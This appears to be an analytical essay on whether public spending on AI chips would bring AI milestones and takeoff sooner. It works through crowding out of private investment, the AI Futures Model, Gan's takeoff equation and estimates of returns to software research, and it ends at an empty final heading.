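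Suppose that investors would buy $1,000 billion of compute this year, and no more because further chips would not earn enough. If the government buys $244 billion of compute and uses it to serve the same customers, the return on additional chips falls, so investors buy only $756 billion. The total is unchanged, and AI milestones arrive at the same time as before. Public purchases would raise the total only if they exceeded all that investors had planned to spend, which no peacetime programme would do.

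This can happen even when private investment is well below the social optimum. Investors who doubt that AI will automate most work may stop at $1 trillion when a better-informed planner would spend far more. But they still buy chips until another one isn't worth its price to them, and public chips reduce the value of another one further. To change the timing of takeoff, the government has to change what investors expect to earn, supply money they cannot raise, or buy something they would not buy.

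| Why private spending falls short | Effect of buying chips publicly | What would add more |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about AI's value | Mostly replaces private purchases | Guaranteed purchases, or proof that AI can do the disputed tasks |
| Limits on borrowing | Adds to the total until companies can finance everything they want | Loans and loan guarantees |
| Benefits that investors cannot capture | Mostly replaces purchases that companies would have made | Research subsidies, or research that no company would fund |
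| Military value that investors ignore | Adds to the total, less whatever higher chip prices discourage | Larger military orders |

Borrowing limits may already be starting to matter, since most of the largest spenders now use more cash than their operations bring in. Public money could keep planned data centres on schedule if lenders refused to cover the difference, but it would have little effect if companies could borrow the same amount elsewhere.

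Military orders are different because the chips do work that investors would not have paid for. Their effect on takeoff depends on whether the military uses the chips to train more capable models. If it only runs existing models, world compute rises but the next AI milestone doesn't come any sooner. The milestone may come later if military demand makes chips more expensive for AI companies.

Early public spending can have its largest effect by removing investors' doubt. In Potlogea and Ho's simulation, doubt and the research wedge together hold back investment equal to 9% of world output, or roughly $10 trillion a year. If a government paid for the training run that took AI past 30% of tasks, it would remove that doubt and bring investors' extra spending forward. This could matter far more than the compute the government bought. The effect is like an earlier wake-up in Davidson's model, and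 it works only once because investors who are already convinced don't need further proof. The fourfold rise in private spending since 2024 suggests that some of this doubt has already gone.

### Research that does not use the chips

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, another of Epoch AI's reviewers, objects that the model in effect ignores superhuman AI. Its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considers most likely. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that some AI researchers find the model far too conservative. Software efficiency in the model could in principle rise by several orders of magnitude in a year, but only if the whole economy grew by more than about 1,000% in the same year. They therefore say the model cannot produce a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense.

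This is because the research equations contain a budget in dollars but no separate term for AI researchers, so more capable AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which leaves more money for research. Epoch AI argues that a budget becomes a better measure of research effort as AI replaces human researchers, and that users can adjust *λ* to reflect this. But *λ* is a fixed exponent, so it cannot represent AI that gets better at research over time.

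Greenblatt also notes that the model has no separate category for experiment compute, although he believes AI companies use more compute for research than for training or useful deployment. In the model, extra chips can train larger systems and run more copies of them, but they do not help test new algorithms. If a government doubled the world's stock of AI chips overnight, the model's algorithms would keep improving at the same rate until the planner changed the research budget.

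## The AI Futures Model: compute for experiments and automated research

The compute that researchers use to test ideas is central to the AI Futures Model, but *GATE* leaves it out. The AI Futures Model simulates a leading company that uses compute to train models, run experiments and run AI workers. State money that bought the company more chips could let it do more of all three.

In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, better software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AI that can do almost everything. Extra chips therefore matter both because they allow larger training runs and because they run experiments that improve software.

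### The three stages

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The forecasters predicted its date by extending METR's trend in time horizons and guessing how long a horizon it would need. They tied the trend to effective compute instead of calendar time, so the predicted date comes earlier if compute grows faster or if AI speeds up research. Extra chips help at this stage by allowing larger training runs and more experiments.

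In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments and learning from their results. Eli Lifland first estimated that a company's best researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as its median researcher, and later raised the estimate to four. If AI improved from median to top taste, the company would gain about as much as it would from running four times as many experiments of the same usefulness. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher.

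In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Coding is so fast by then that speeding it up further adds little, and progress depends mainly on research taste and compute for experiments.

The milestones limit how much compute AI workers may use. The Automated Coder must match a present-day company's human coders while using 5% of that company's compute. The Superhuman AI Researcher gets only 1% for choosing and interpreting experiments, because companies now put less labour into that work than into coding. Since both tests refer to a present-day company, buying chips to run more copies of a weaker system does not bring either milestone closer. In Davidson's model, buying chips can bring automation closer, because automating a task also requires enough compute to run AI at scale.

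### Why faster coding makes experiments scarce

Suppose an experiment takes two days to program and two days to run. If AI makes programming 20 times faster, the whole cycle falls from 4 days to 2.1, so research goes only about twice as fast because the computation still takes two days.

In this example, automating coding makes extra chips more valuable. Before automation, doubling the company's chips would have cut experiments to one day and the whole cycle from four days to three, making research a third faster. After automation, the same doubling cuts the cycle from 2.1 days to 1.1, making research 90% faster.

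The AI Futures Model has a similar limit, but the forecasters are unsure how strict it is. Lifland expects companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute, which would weaken the limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, wants to examine delays caused by doing steps in sequence. If researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, more chips help less than the example suggests.

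Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that recent progress rules out the strictest versions of the compute limit, because more AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute. He still considers it plausible that compute will limit research later, as AI labour becomes more abundant.

### What the comparison with AI 2027 measures

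The same group published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. Its forecasts used an earlier model whose main milestone was the superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a company with 30 copies of every coder, each as skilled as the company's best and working 30 times faster. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model predicted this milestone for January 2027, and the new one predicts it for December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes.

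| Change from the old model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input to research | 1 year |

Two of these changes concern compute, but neither delay is an estimate of what a spending jump would do. The third row combines compute with hiring and describes slower growth over several years. When the forecasters published the new model, the milestone was six years away. Reaching it a year sooner would require progress to be about a fifth faster throughout. By the simple formula for logarithmic returns, a single tenfold jump in compute would save a similar amount of time, 10 to 17 months.

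The last row compares two theories of research, not two amounts of compute. In the old model, software progress depended only on labour, so AI could speed it up without more experiments. In the new model, it also depends on compute. The milestone comes a year later in the new model because AI labour speeds up research less, so the delay does not show how much time more chips would save.

The changes also interact, so the size of each delay may depend on the order in which the forecasters made them. Slower growth in compute can reduce the number of experiments only in a model that already includes experiments.

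The second row also matters for public spending. In the old model, AI that permanently doubled the speed of research would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. The forecasters later recognised this as a mistake, because software improvements get harder to find. The same mistake applied to government money would imply that a single jump in research spending accelerates progress forever. In the new model, the jump's effect on the growth rate fades.

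### The taste-only singularity

AI with better research taste learns more from each experiment, which leads to better software, and better software in turn improves the AI's taste. The AI Futures Project asks whether this loop could accelerate after full automation of AI research even if compute and coding stopped improving. If each doubling of research speed took less time than the last, the result would be a taste-only singularity. This calculation leaves out the limits of intelligence.

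Let *b* be the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. It depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, *β*, and how quickly taste improves as software does, *τ*:

*b* = 2^(*β*/*τ* − 1)

In the median case *β* is 0.315 and *τ* is 0.248, so *b* is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first takes four months, four doublings take 21.5 months. In the *AI 2027* model, *b* was about 0.7, so the same four doublings would take ten months.

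Doublings get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* model. Fast takeoffs are more common when the first milestone comes early. Among simulations that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a lower *b* than the *AI 2027* model.

Growth in compute can keep doublings from getting slower. In the median case, research has to speed up by an extra 20% during each doubling to keep the next one from taking longer. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, compute has to grow by about 45%. Training compute now grows that much in just under three months, and the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows that much in about five months. The calculation leaves out the benefit of larger training runs, so the required growth is probably smaller.

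A one-time doubling of compute would offset the slowdown from nearly two doublings of research speed, after which each doubling would again take longer than the last. If doublings get shorter even without added compute, ordinary compute growth contributes less and less to each one, because compute has less time to grow.

### When progress fizzles

In some simulations, self-improvement stalls before AI becomes superintelligent, and takeoff can finish only when more compute arrives. A government that supplied that compute could shorten takeoff by much more than the few months an Apollo-sized programme would otherwise save. After full automation, public money matters most in these simulations, because AI labour cannot make up for the missing chips.

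The *AI 2027* takeoff model held compute fixed, so a takeoff that failed to accelerate could last a very long time. The new model includes growth in compute and produces fewer very slow takeoffs. The AI Futures Project thinks the new model still produces too many, because it leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy.

Partly for this reason, Lifland's own forecast raises the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, but raises the chance within one year only from 26% to 30%. New hardware takes time to build, so he expects it to speed up slow takeoffs much more than fast ones. Brendan Halstead makes a similar adjustment in the August 2026 forecast by capping each simulated takeoff from Automated Coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or leaving it uncapped,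 with equal probability.

### Later timelines and faster takeoff

Short timelines usually go with fast takeoffs in the model, partly because the same parameters make automation more useful before and after the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo suspects that later milestones could also lead to faster takeoffs, because companies would have accumulated far more chips by then. The first methods to reach the milestones might also use compute very inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

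This could happen if AI needs a new idea more than it needs larger training runs. Kokotajlo considers two current weaknesses especially plausible obstacles: AI may be unable to keep learning while it works, and it needs far more data than people to learn the same thing. If one of them delayed the Automated Coder until 2032, a government that doubled the stock of chips in 2028 might hardly change when takeoff starts. But once researchers solved the problem, they would have twice as much compute to exploit the solution, so takeoff would be shorter.

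The rule that an early spending jump barely changes takeoff length therefore holds only if compute determines when takeoff starts. If a missing idea determines the start, even very early spending can make takeoff faster.

### Testing changes in compute directly

The August 2026 version of the model is better suited to testing changes in compute because a company must spend compute on training before a new algorithm improves its best AI. In the earlier version, the improvement was immediate. The AI Futures Project found that this change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

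The idea can be written as an equation. If *E* is effective training compute, *T* is the computation spent on training each year and *S* is software efficiency, then

d*E*/d*t* = *T* × *S*

A spending jump raises *T* immediately, but *E* has to accumulate. If effective compute is growing 17.5-fold a year and a tenfold jump in training compute does not affect algorithms, effective compute is 5.6 times what it would have been without the jump after three months, 7.9 times after six and 9.5 times after a year. The jump therefore has most of its effect within six months of the chips coming online. That is quick relative to a long takeoff, but not to one that lasts less than a year.

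In AI Futures Model simulations that use this equation, two companies stop adding compute when they reach a milestone, and one of them also loses 90% of its compute. That company takes about six times as long as the other to reach the next milestone in the median case (80% range: 3.5 to 8 times).

Immediately after the cut, its progress is ten times slower. It then recovers somewhat, because better software makes the remaining chips more productive. Let *k* be the size of the cut and *N* the eventual slowdown. To reach the same capability with less computation, the company needs *k*/*N* times as much software efficiency. Improvements have become harder to find by a factor of (*k*/*N*)^*β*, and with fewer experiments, research effort is lower by a factor of *k*^*λ*. Together these give

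*N* = *k*^*λ* × (*k*/*N*)^*β*

and therefore

*N* = *k*^((*λ* + *β*)/(1 + *β*))

If research effort is proportional to experiment compute, *λ* is 1 and a tenfold cut in that compute makes progress ten times slower. If *λ* is smaller, labour makes up for part of the loss. The median sixfold slowdown corresponds to an exponent of about 0.78. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. The estimate of how strongly research depends on experiments comes from a poll of AI researchers.

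If the same relation holds for increases, doubling the compute of a company that would otherwise add none would make it progress 1.7 times as fast. An Apollo-sized increase of 29% would make it progress 1.2 times as fast and shorten a one-year passage by about two months. But the simulations tested a large cut, and a company may find it harder to use extra chips well than to manage with fewer. The benefit is also smaller if compute would have kept growing anyway.

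Compute matters at least as much after coding is automated as before. A tenfold cut in compute two years before the Automated Coder slows progress about fivefold in the median case. The same cut during takeoff slows it somewhat more, because research then depends more on experiments and less on human labour. This counts against the claim that extra money matters mainly before full automation, at least when the effect is measured as a proportion of the time remaining.

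The claim holds up better when the effect is measured in months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* examines a rule that would take effect when companies reach the Automated Coder. Companies would have to use 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Most of the time this adds comes at relatively low levels of capability. A proportional slowdown adds the most months where progress already takes longest, so a proportional speed-up should also save the most months there.

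The forecasters also tested a rule under which companies could use only AI trained at least nine months earlier for their research. Under this rule, progress is faster than under the compute rule at low levels of capability and slower at high ones, because nine months of progress makes a much bigger difference to the quality of AI researchers near the end of takeoff.

The exponent is also roughly consistent with the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean estimate for a 15% cap on compute for capability research. In their example, capability research uses 64% of a company's compute before the cap, so the cap cuts that research's compute by a factor of 4.3. Progress would then be about three times slower, and a little under six months of normal progress would take about a year and a half.

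None of these tests adds a government programme. To add one, a modeller would first have to update the baseline. Halstead notes that the projections of compute and staff date from December 2025, and he now expects more investment than he did then. Anyone who added the public money to the old projections and compared the result with actual spending could mistake private growth for the government's contribution.

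### How the forecasts changed in 2026

In December 2025, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was the middle of 2032. Kokotajlo's was late 2029, and by April he had moved it to mid-2028, as the AI Futures Project reported. Both forecasts depended heavily on how they extended the trend in time horizons. If Kokotajlo had assumed steady exponential growth instead of accelerating growth, his model would have given 2034.

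METR suggested that estimates of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range, and Lifland and colleagues added such estimates in August. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already making coding twice as fast and that coding would be 20 times as fast at the Automated Coder milestone. The gain above normal speed therefore had to rise from 1 to 19. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, so the rise would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which again pointed to the middle of 2028.

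This short calculation does not include compute as an input, so it cannot show what a spending jump would do. In the full model, the same estimates help set how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires, and projected compute then affects when the Automated Coder arrives.

By November, the forecasters estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was more than they had expected and five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their December model, by contrast, had put the superhuman coder five years later than the old model did. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched this speed-up, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because this implies slower growth since then. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and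 mid-2028.

The filtered result depends on a single estimate, and METR acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence behind it has several plausible interpretations. The filter also disproportionately keeps simulations in which AI labour is very effective, so the December figure of 38% for a taste-only singularity is probably now too low. Davidson, too, now thinks it moderately more likely that AI progress will accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, but far from inevitable.

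If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by mid-2028, most data centres that a government starts to fund in January 2027 will open too late to affect the arrival date. The government could still give the leading company existing chips. With an exponent of 0.78, the four- to fivefold increase that Berg and Ho expect from consolidation would make progress about three times as fast, if the company could start using the chips within a few months.

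## The same jump early and late in takeoff: a worked example

Extra chips speed up a leading company only if they arrive while there is still progress to make. Gan's small takeoff model can show how much the arrival date matters. In that model, doubling compute at the Automated Coder shortens an 18-month passage to 14.4 months. The equations have exact solutions, so readers can check the results by hand.

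### The equation and its inputs

Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. In Gan's equation, it grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *θ* × *e*^(*ρF*) × (*xK*)^*ε*

*K* is the company's total compute, and *x* is the share it uses for capability research, 50% in the baseline. The exponent *ε* determines how strongly extra compute speeds up research. The factor *e*^(*ρF*) represents help from AI, which grows as AI becomes more capable, and *θ* sets the overall speed. Four assumptions give the equation its numbers:

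- **Takeoff lasts 18 months.** This comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and called itself highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan notes that the group's published forecasts for the same passage had medians of 9 to 18 months, and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.
- **Compute doubles every six months.** Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites a 2022 estimate by Sevilla and colleagues of growth in training compute since the early 2010s. That estimate describes training runs, whereas *K* is everything a company owns or rents.
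- **Help from AI makes research ten times as fast by the end of takeoff.** Gan assumes this figure, which leaves out the growth in compute.
- ***ε* is 1/2.** Gan assumes this too. It means that four times the compute makes research twice as fast.

### A jump at the start

Gan varies the share of compute that goes to research, not the amount a government spends. The results below come from putting a spending jump into Gan's published equation and do not appear in Gan's papers.

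Dividing both sides of the equation by *θe*^(*ρF*) leaves only research capacity, (*xK*)^*ε*, on the right. Adding up both sides over time shows that the company needs a fixed total of research capacity to get from one milestone to the next, however quickly it accumulates. With *ε* at 1/2 and compute doubling every six months, research capacity doubles every 12 months. The total accumulated by month *T* is then proportional to 2^(*T*/12) − 1, which is 1.828 after 18 months.

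A jump that multiplies compute by *m* at the start multiplies research capacity by √*m* from then on. The new takeoff length, *T*, must satisfy

√*m* × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 1.828

For a fourfold jump, √*m* is 2, so 2^(*T*/12) is 1 + 1.828/2, or 1.914, and *T* is 11.2 months. The table below gives the results for other jumps and the time each would save if it came halfway through the capability scale instead.

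| Jump in research compute | Takeoff length with the jump at the start | Months saved at the start | Months saved halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29-fold (an Apollo-sized programme) | 16.6 months | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 2-fold | 14.4 months | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| 4-fold | 11.2 months | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 7.9 months | 10.1 | 1.9 |
| 100-fold | 2.9 months | 15.1 | 2.6 |

A tenfold jump makes research √10, or about 3.2, times as fast at any given capability and date. Dividing 18 months by 3.2 gives 5.7 months, but takeoff lasts 7.9 months because ordinary compute growth has less time to speed up research. The jump would shorten takeoff more if ordinary growth were slower. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of chips sold each quarter does, and takeoff still lasted 18 months without the jump, a tenfold jump would cut it to 7.1 months.

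The hundredfold result is not realistic, even if a government could pay for it, because the equation leaves out the time that training or a sequence of experiments takes. A passage of 2.9 months would be shorter than a single long training run.

### A jump later in takeoff

The company takes 15.1 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and 2.9 months to cover the second. By the end, research is about 28 times as fast as at the start, because compute growth contributes a factor of 2.8 and better AI a factor of 10.

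If a jump arrives in month *t*, everything up to that month stays the same and only the remaining research goes faster. The new end date, *T*, is given by

2^(*T*/12) = 2^(*t*/12) + (2.828 − 2^(*t*/12)) / √*m*

At the halfway point, 2^(*t*/12) is 2.389. With a tenfold jump at that point, takeoff ends when the expression reaches 2.389 + 0.439/3.162, or 2.528, which happens in month 16.1. The jump saves only 1.9 months, compared with 10.1 for the same jump at the start.

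A tenfold jump in compute makes research 3.2 times as fast whenever it comes. It saves a larger share of the remaining time at the halfway point of takeoff (67%) than at the start (56%). But with 2.9 months left, no jump can save more than 2.9 months.

The same equation can also describe a jump before takeoff. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies it below the Automated Coder milestone too, to represent a country that has not yet reached that point. Applying it this way to a tenfold jump gives the first two rows of this table.

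| Arrival of a tenfold jump | Start comes earlier by | End comes earlier by | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months before the original start | 12.5 months | 16.9 months | 13.5 months |
| 12 months before | 7.2 months | 14.3 months | 10.9 months |
| At the start | 0 | 10.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 6 months after | 0 | 7.2 months | 10.8 months |
| 12 months after | 0 | 3.9 months | 14.1 months |
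| 15.1 months after (halfway in capability) | 0 | 1.9 months | 16.1 months |
| 17 months after | 0 | 0.7 months | 17.3 months |

The earlier the jump, the sooner takeoff ends, but takeoff is shortest when the jump coincides with its start. A jump many years before takeoff would bring both the start and the end forward by almost 20 months, leaving the length at 18 months. Even a jump two years before the start is too late to have this full effect, because research done before the jump still makes up much of the total that the company needs.

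A late jump also leaves less time at the most advanced stage. The company takes 1.6 months to cover the second half of the capability scale if the tenfold jump comes at the start, and one month if it comes at the halfway point. The early jump would give people longer to respond to the most capable systems, although those systems would arrive much sooner.

### Which assumptions matter

Help from AI cancels out of the equation for *T*, so the assumption that research becomes ten times as fast does not affect how much time a jump in a given month saves, but it does determine how capable AI is in that month. If AI did not speed up research at all and takeoff still lasted 18 months, the company would reach the halfway point after 11.2 months, and a tenfold jump then would save 4.3 months. If AI made research a hundred times as fast by the end, the company would reach the halfway point in about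 month 17, and the same jump would save only 0.7 months. The more AI accelerates its own development, the more of the capability gain comes in the final weeks, when money can save very little time.

The exponent *ε* matters a great deal for an early jump but hardly at all for a late one. In this table, *θ* is adjusted to keep the baseline at 18 months.

| *ε* | Takeoff length after a tenfold jump at the start | Months saved at the start | Months left at the halfway point | Months saved halfway |
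|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.2 months | 6.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 months | 10.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 5.9 months | 12.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4.6 months | 13.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

A higher *ε* makes a jump speed up research more, but it does the same for ordinary compute growth, which leaves less time after the halfway point, so the two effects nearly cancel.

Gan's value for *ε* may be too low. In AI Futures Model simulations, a tenfold cut in compute produced a roughly sixfold slowdown, which corresponds to an *ε* of about 0.78 in Gan's equation, with an 80% range of 0.54 to 0.90. At 0.78, a tenfold jump at the start would shorten takeoff to 5.7 months. The simulations tested a cut rather than a jump, but they are a better guide to *ε* than Gan's value, which is a round number chosen for illustration.

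### New chips and redirected chips

A government that waited for the Automated Coder before ordering new data centres would get little speedup for its money in this model. The largest American sites have taken between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, so the fastest would open in month 12 and most after takeoff ended. Even if the fastest site multiplied the company's research compute by ten, it would shorten takeoff by only 3.9 months. Doubling research compute with existing chips on the first day would shorten it by 3.6 months.

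The conclusion depends on how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff took nine months, a site that opened a year after the Automated Coder would open too late to affect it. If takeoff took 36 months, a tenfold jump in month 12 would still shorten it by about a year.

Companies can reassign chips much faster than they can build data centres. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives an example. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing capacity used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Because OpenAI was moving capacity between its own models, this example is weak evidence of how long a transfer between companies would take.

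Redirecting chips within a company has a limited effect because research already uses so many of them. Gan calculates that raising research's share from 50% to 95%, with the rest going to safety work and nothing to customers, would shorten takeoff only to 14.6 months. Some companies may have even fewer chips to redirect. Gan cites one laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If all of that 73% was already research, moving the remaining 27% to research would raise research compute 1.37-fold and shorten takeoff by 1.7 months.

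Combining several companies' chips would do much more. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation would give the largest American project four to five times as much compute. This implies a takeoff of 10.3 to 11.2 months if the project could use all the chips from the first day, which would save seven or eight months without any new construction. The chips might not all be suitable, though. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" but warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure may not suit its needs if they change.

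Redirected chips can help even more when a project is behind. In Gan's example, a country six months behind a rival that has stopped developing AI needs 12 months to catch up. With as much compute as the rival, it would need 4.4 months. Most of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader's methods, so this result does not apply to a leading project, which has nobody to copy.

Chips can also accumulate during a pause. In Gan's model, a company's compute quadruples in a year whether or not the company does research. A company that paused for a year at the Automated Coder would therefore restart research with the equivalent of a fourfold jump in compute and reach TED-AI 11.2 months after that. The year's pause would delay TED-AI by only 5.2 months. The AI Futures Project worries that if an international pause collapsed, a large stock of compute that nobody had been using to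 improve AI could cause a very fast takeoff.

### Where AI research stood in late 2026

AI companies had probably not reached the start of Gan's 18 months by November 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than people.

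Human researchers still did much of the important work. They set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents produced. Humans stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that researchers had delegated these tasks, and researchers presumably delegate what they expect agents to do well. Success also varied greatly with the type of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed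 at 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

A company whose agents fail at three-quarters of an important type of programming still needs its human engineers, so it has not reached the Automated Coder milestone. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That researcher would work under human supervision, so it would not mark the end of takeoff in Gan's model, where takeoff ends when AI outperforms top experts in virtually every field.

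We cannot tell from OpenAI's figures how much of its progress came from agents and how much from chips. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August as researchers used coding agents more, but the company's compute had also grown significantly. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks.

If takeoff has not started, public money committed now could still arrive in time, depending on when the Automated Coder appears. In August, median forecasts of its arrival within the AI Futures Project ranged from 2027 to 2030. Suppose a government commits money in January 2027, and the new chips start work a year later and raise the leading company's research compute by 29%, as an Apollo-sized programme might. If the Automated Coder arrives in July 2027, the chips start work six months into takeoff and bring its end forward by about one month. If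 the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive in January 2030, the chips start work two years before takeoff would have begun. They bring the end of takeoff forward by two months but also its start by 1.6 months, so takeoff is only about 11 days shorter.

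## When self-improving software makes spending nearly irrelevant

In Gan's equation, the help that AI gives to research is a fixed function of capability. Once AI does all the research, a modeller can instead calculate the amount of research from the number of AI researchers a company can run, which depends on its chips and the efficiency of its software. If better software lets the company run enough additional AI researchers, progress can accelerate without new chips.

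### A law for research done entirely by AI

Let *C* be the company's stock of compute and *A* the efficiency of its software. The number of AI researchers it can run is proportional to *C* × *A*, because a company can run twice as many on twice the chips, or on the same chips with software that needs half the computation. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by a factor of 2^*λ*, where *λ* is usually below 1 because of duplicated work. As before, *β* sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. Together these give

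growth rate of *A* = *k* × (*C* × *A*)^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*) = *k* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

where *k* is a constant. Better software raises the growth rate through *λ* and lowers it through *β*. The returns to software research, *r*, are the ratio *λ*/*β*. They measure how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If compute is fixed, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, they all take the same time, and if *r* is below 1, they get longer and progress slows.

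When *r* is above 1, the equation has *A* reaching infinity after a finite time

*T* = 1 / ((*λ* − *β*) × *g*)

where *g* is the growth rate of *A* at the start. Real software has limits, so *T* is best read as the time in which everything that can happen quickly will have happened. Since *g* is proportional to *C*^*λ*, *T* is proportional to *C*^(−*λ*). A spending jump of size *m* on the first day therefore saves *T* × (1 − *m*^(−*λ*)), which is always less than *T*. The time needed to reach any finite level of software shrinks by the same proportion.

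When *r* is below 1, software can keep growing exponentially only if compute does. Software's growth rate then settles at *r*/(1 − *r*) times that of compute, and a jump eventually raises *A* by a factor of *m*^(*r*/(1 − *r*)).

### Examples on both sides of the threshold

Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and software doubles in a month when AI takes over the research. If *r* is 1.2, *T* is 14.4 months. Doubling the company's compute on the first day cuts *T* to 9.5 months and a tenfold increase cuts it to 3.6 months, but no amount of spending could save more than the original 14.4 months.

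If *r* is 0.8, doubling compute eventually makes software 16 times as efficient as it would have been. If *r* is 0.95, the factor is 2¹⁹, or about 520,000. But most of that gain takes a very long time to appear. With compute otherwise fixed, the company's software would be 25 times as efficient after one year and about 23,000 times as efficient after ten.

The table gives the number of months that the same doubling of compute saves on the way to various levels of software efficiency.

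| *r* | 1,000-fold better software | Million-fold | Billion-fold | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 23 | 71 | No limit |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 14 | No limit |
| 1.05 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 17 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

Below the threshold of 1, the time saved by doubling compute keeps growing as the target gets more distant, while above it the saving levels off. The saving doesn't change abruptly at 1. For a thousandfold improvement, which might be all a government cares about, doubling compute saves between two and a half and six months across the whole range.

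The large savings in the upper rows also depend on compute staying constant. If compute were growing fivefold a year, doubling it would eventually save about five months for any *r* below 1, because compute would double in that time anyway. In that case, the growth rate of spending matters more than its level. At *r* = 0.8, software eventually improves 16-fold for every doubling of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve software's for as long as the slower growth in spending lasted.

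### How large the returns are

Forethought, a research group, has published the most detailed estimates of *r*. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the research workforce had grown. They estimated that the efficiency of language models doubled about every six months. This is between an estimate of eight months for training and one of 3.6 months based on the cost of running a model, though the latter also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Their best guess for *r* was 1 to 4, which they lowered to roughly 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stopped growing.

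Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, narrowed this to a median of 1.2. They started with a figure from the best available data, which is on image recognition, and adjusted it in steps.

| Consideration | *r* after including it |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision, per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
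| Developers improve models after training, for example by fine-tuning | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Researchers will have used up more of the easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

Holding the supply of compute fixed lowers the estimate of *r* from 4 to 1.7. By this estimate, more than half of AI companies' past returns came from doing research with a growing supply of chips. Most of the adjustments are judgement calls. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 58% chance that *r* starts above 1.

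Other estimates also fall on both sides of the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. Like the 1.4 in the table, these figures come from periods when researchers' compute was growing, so they do not directly show what would happen without that growth.

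### How fast and how far an explosion would go

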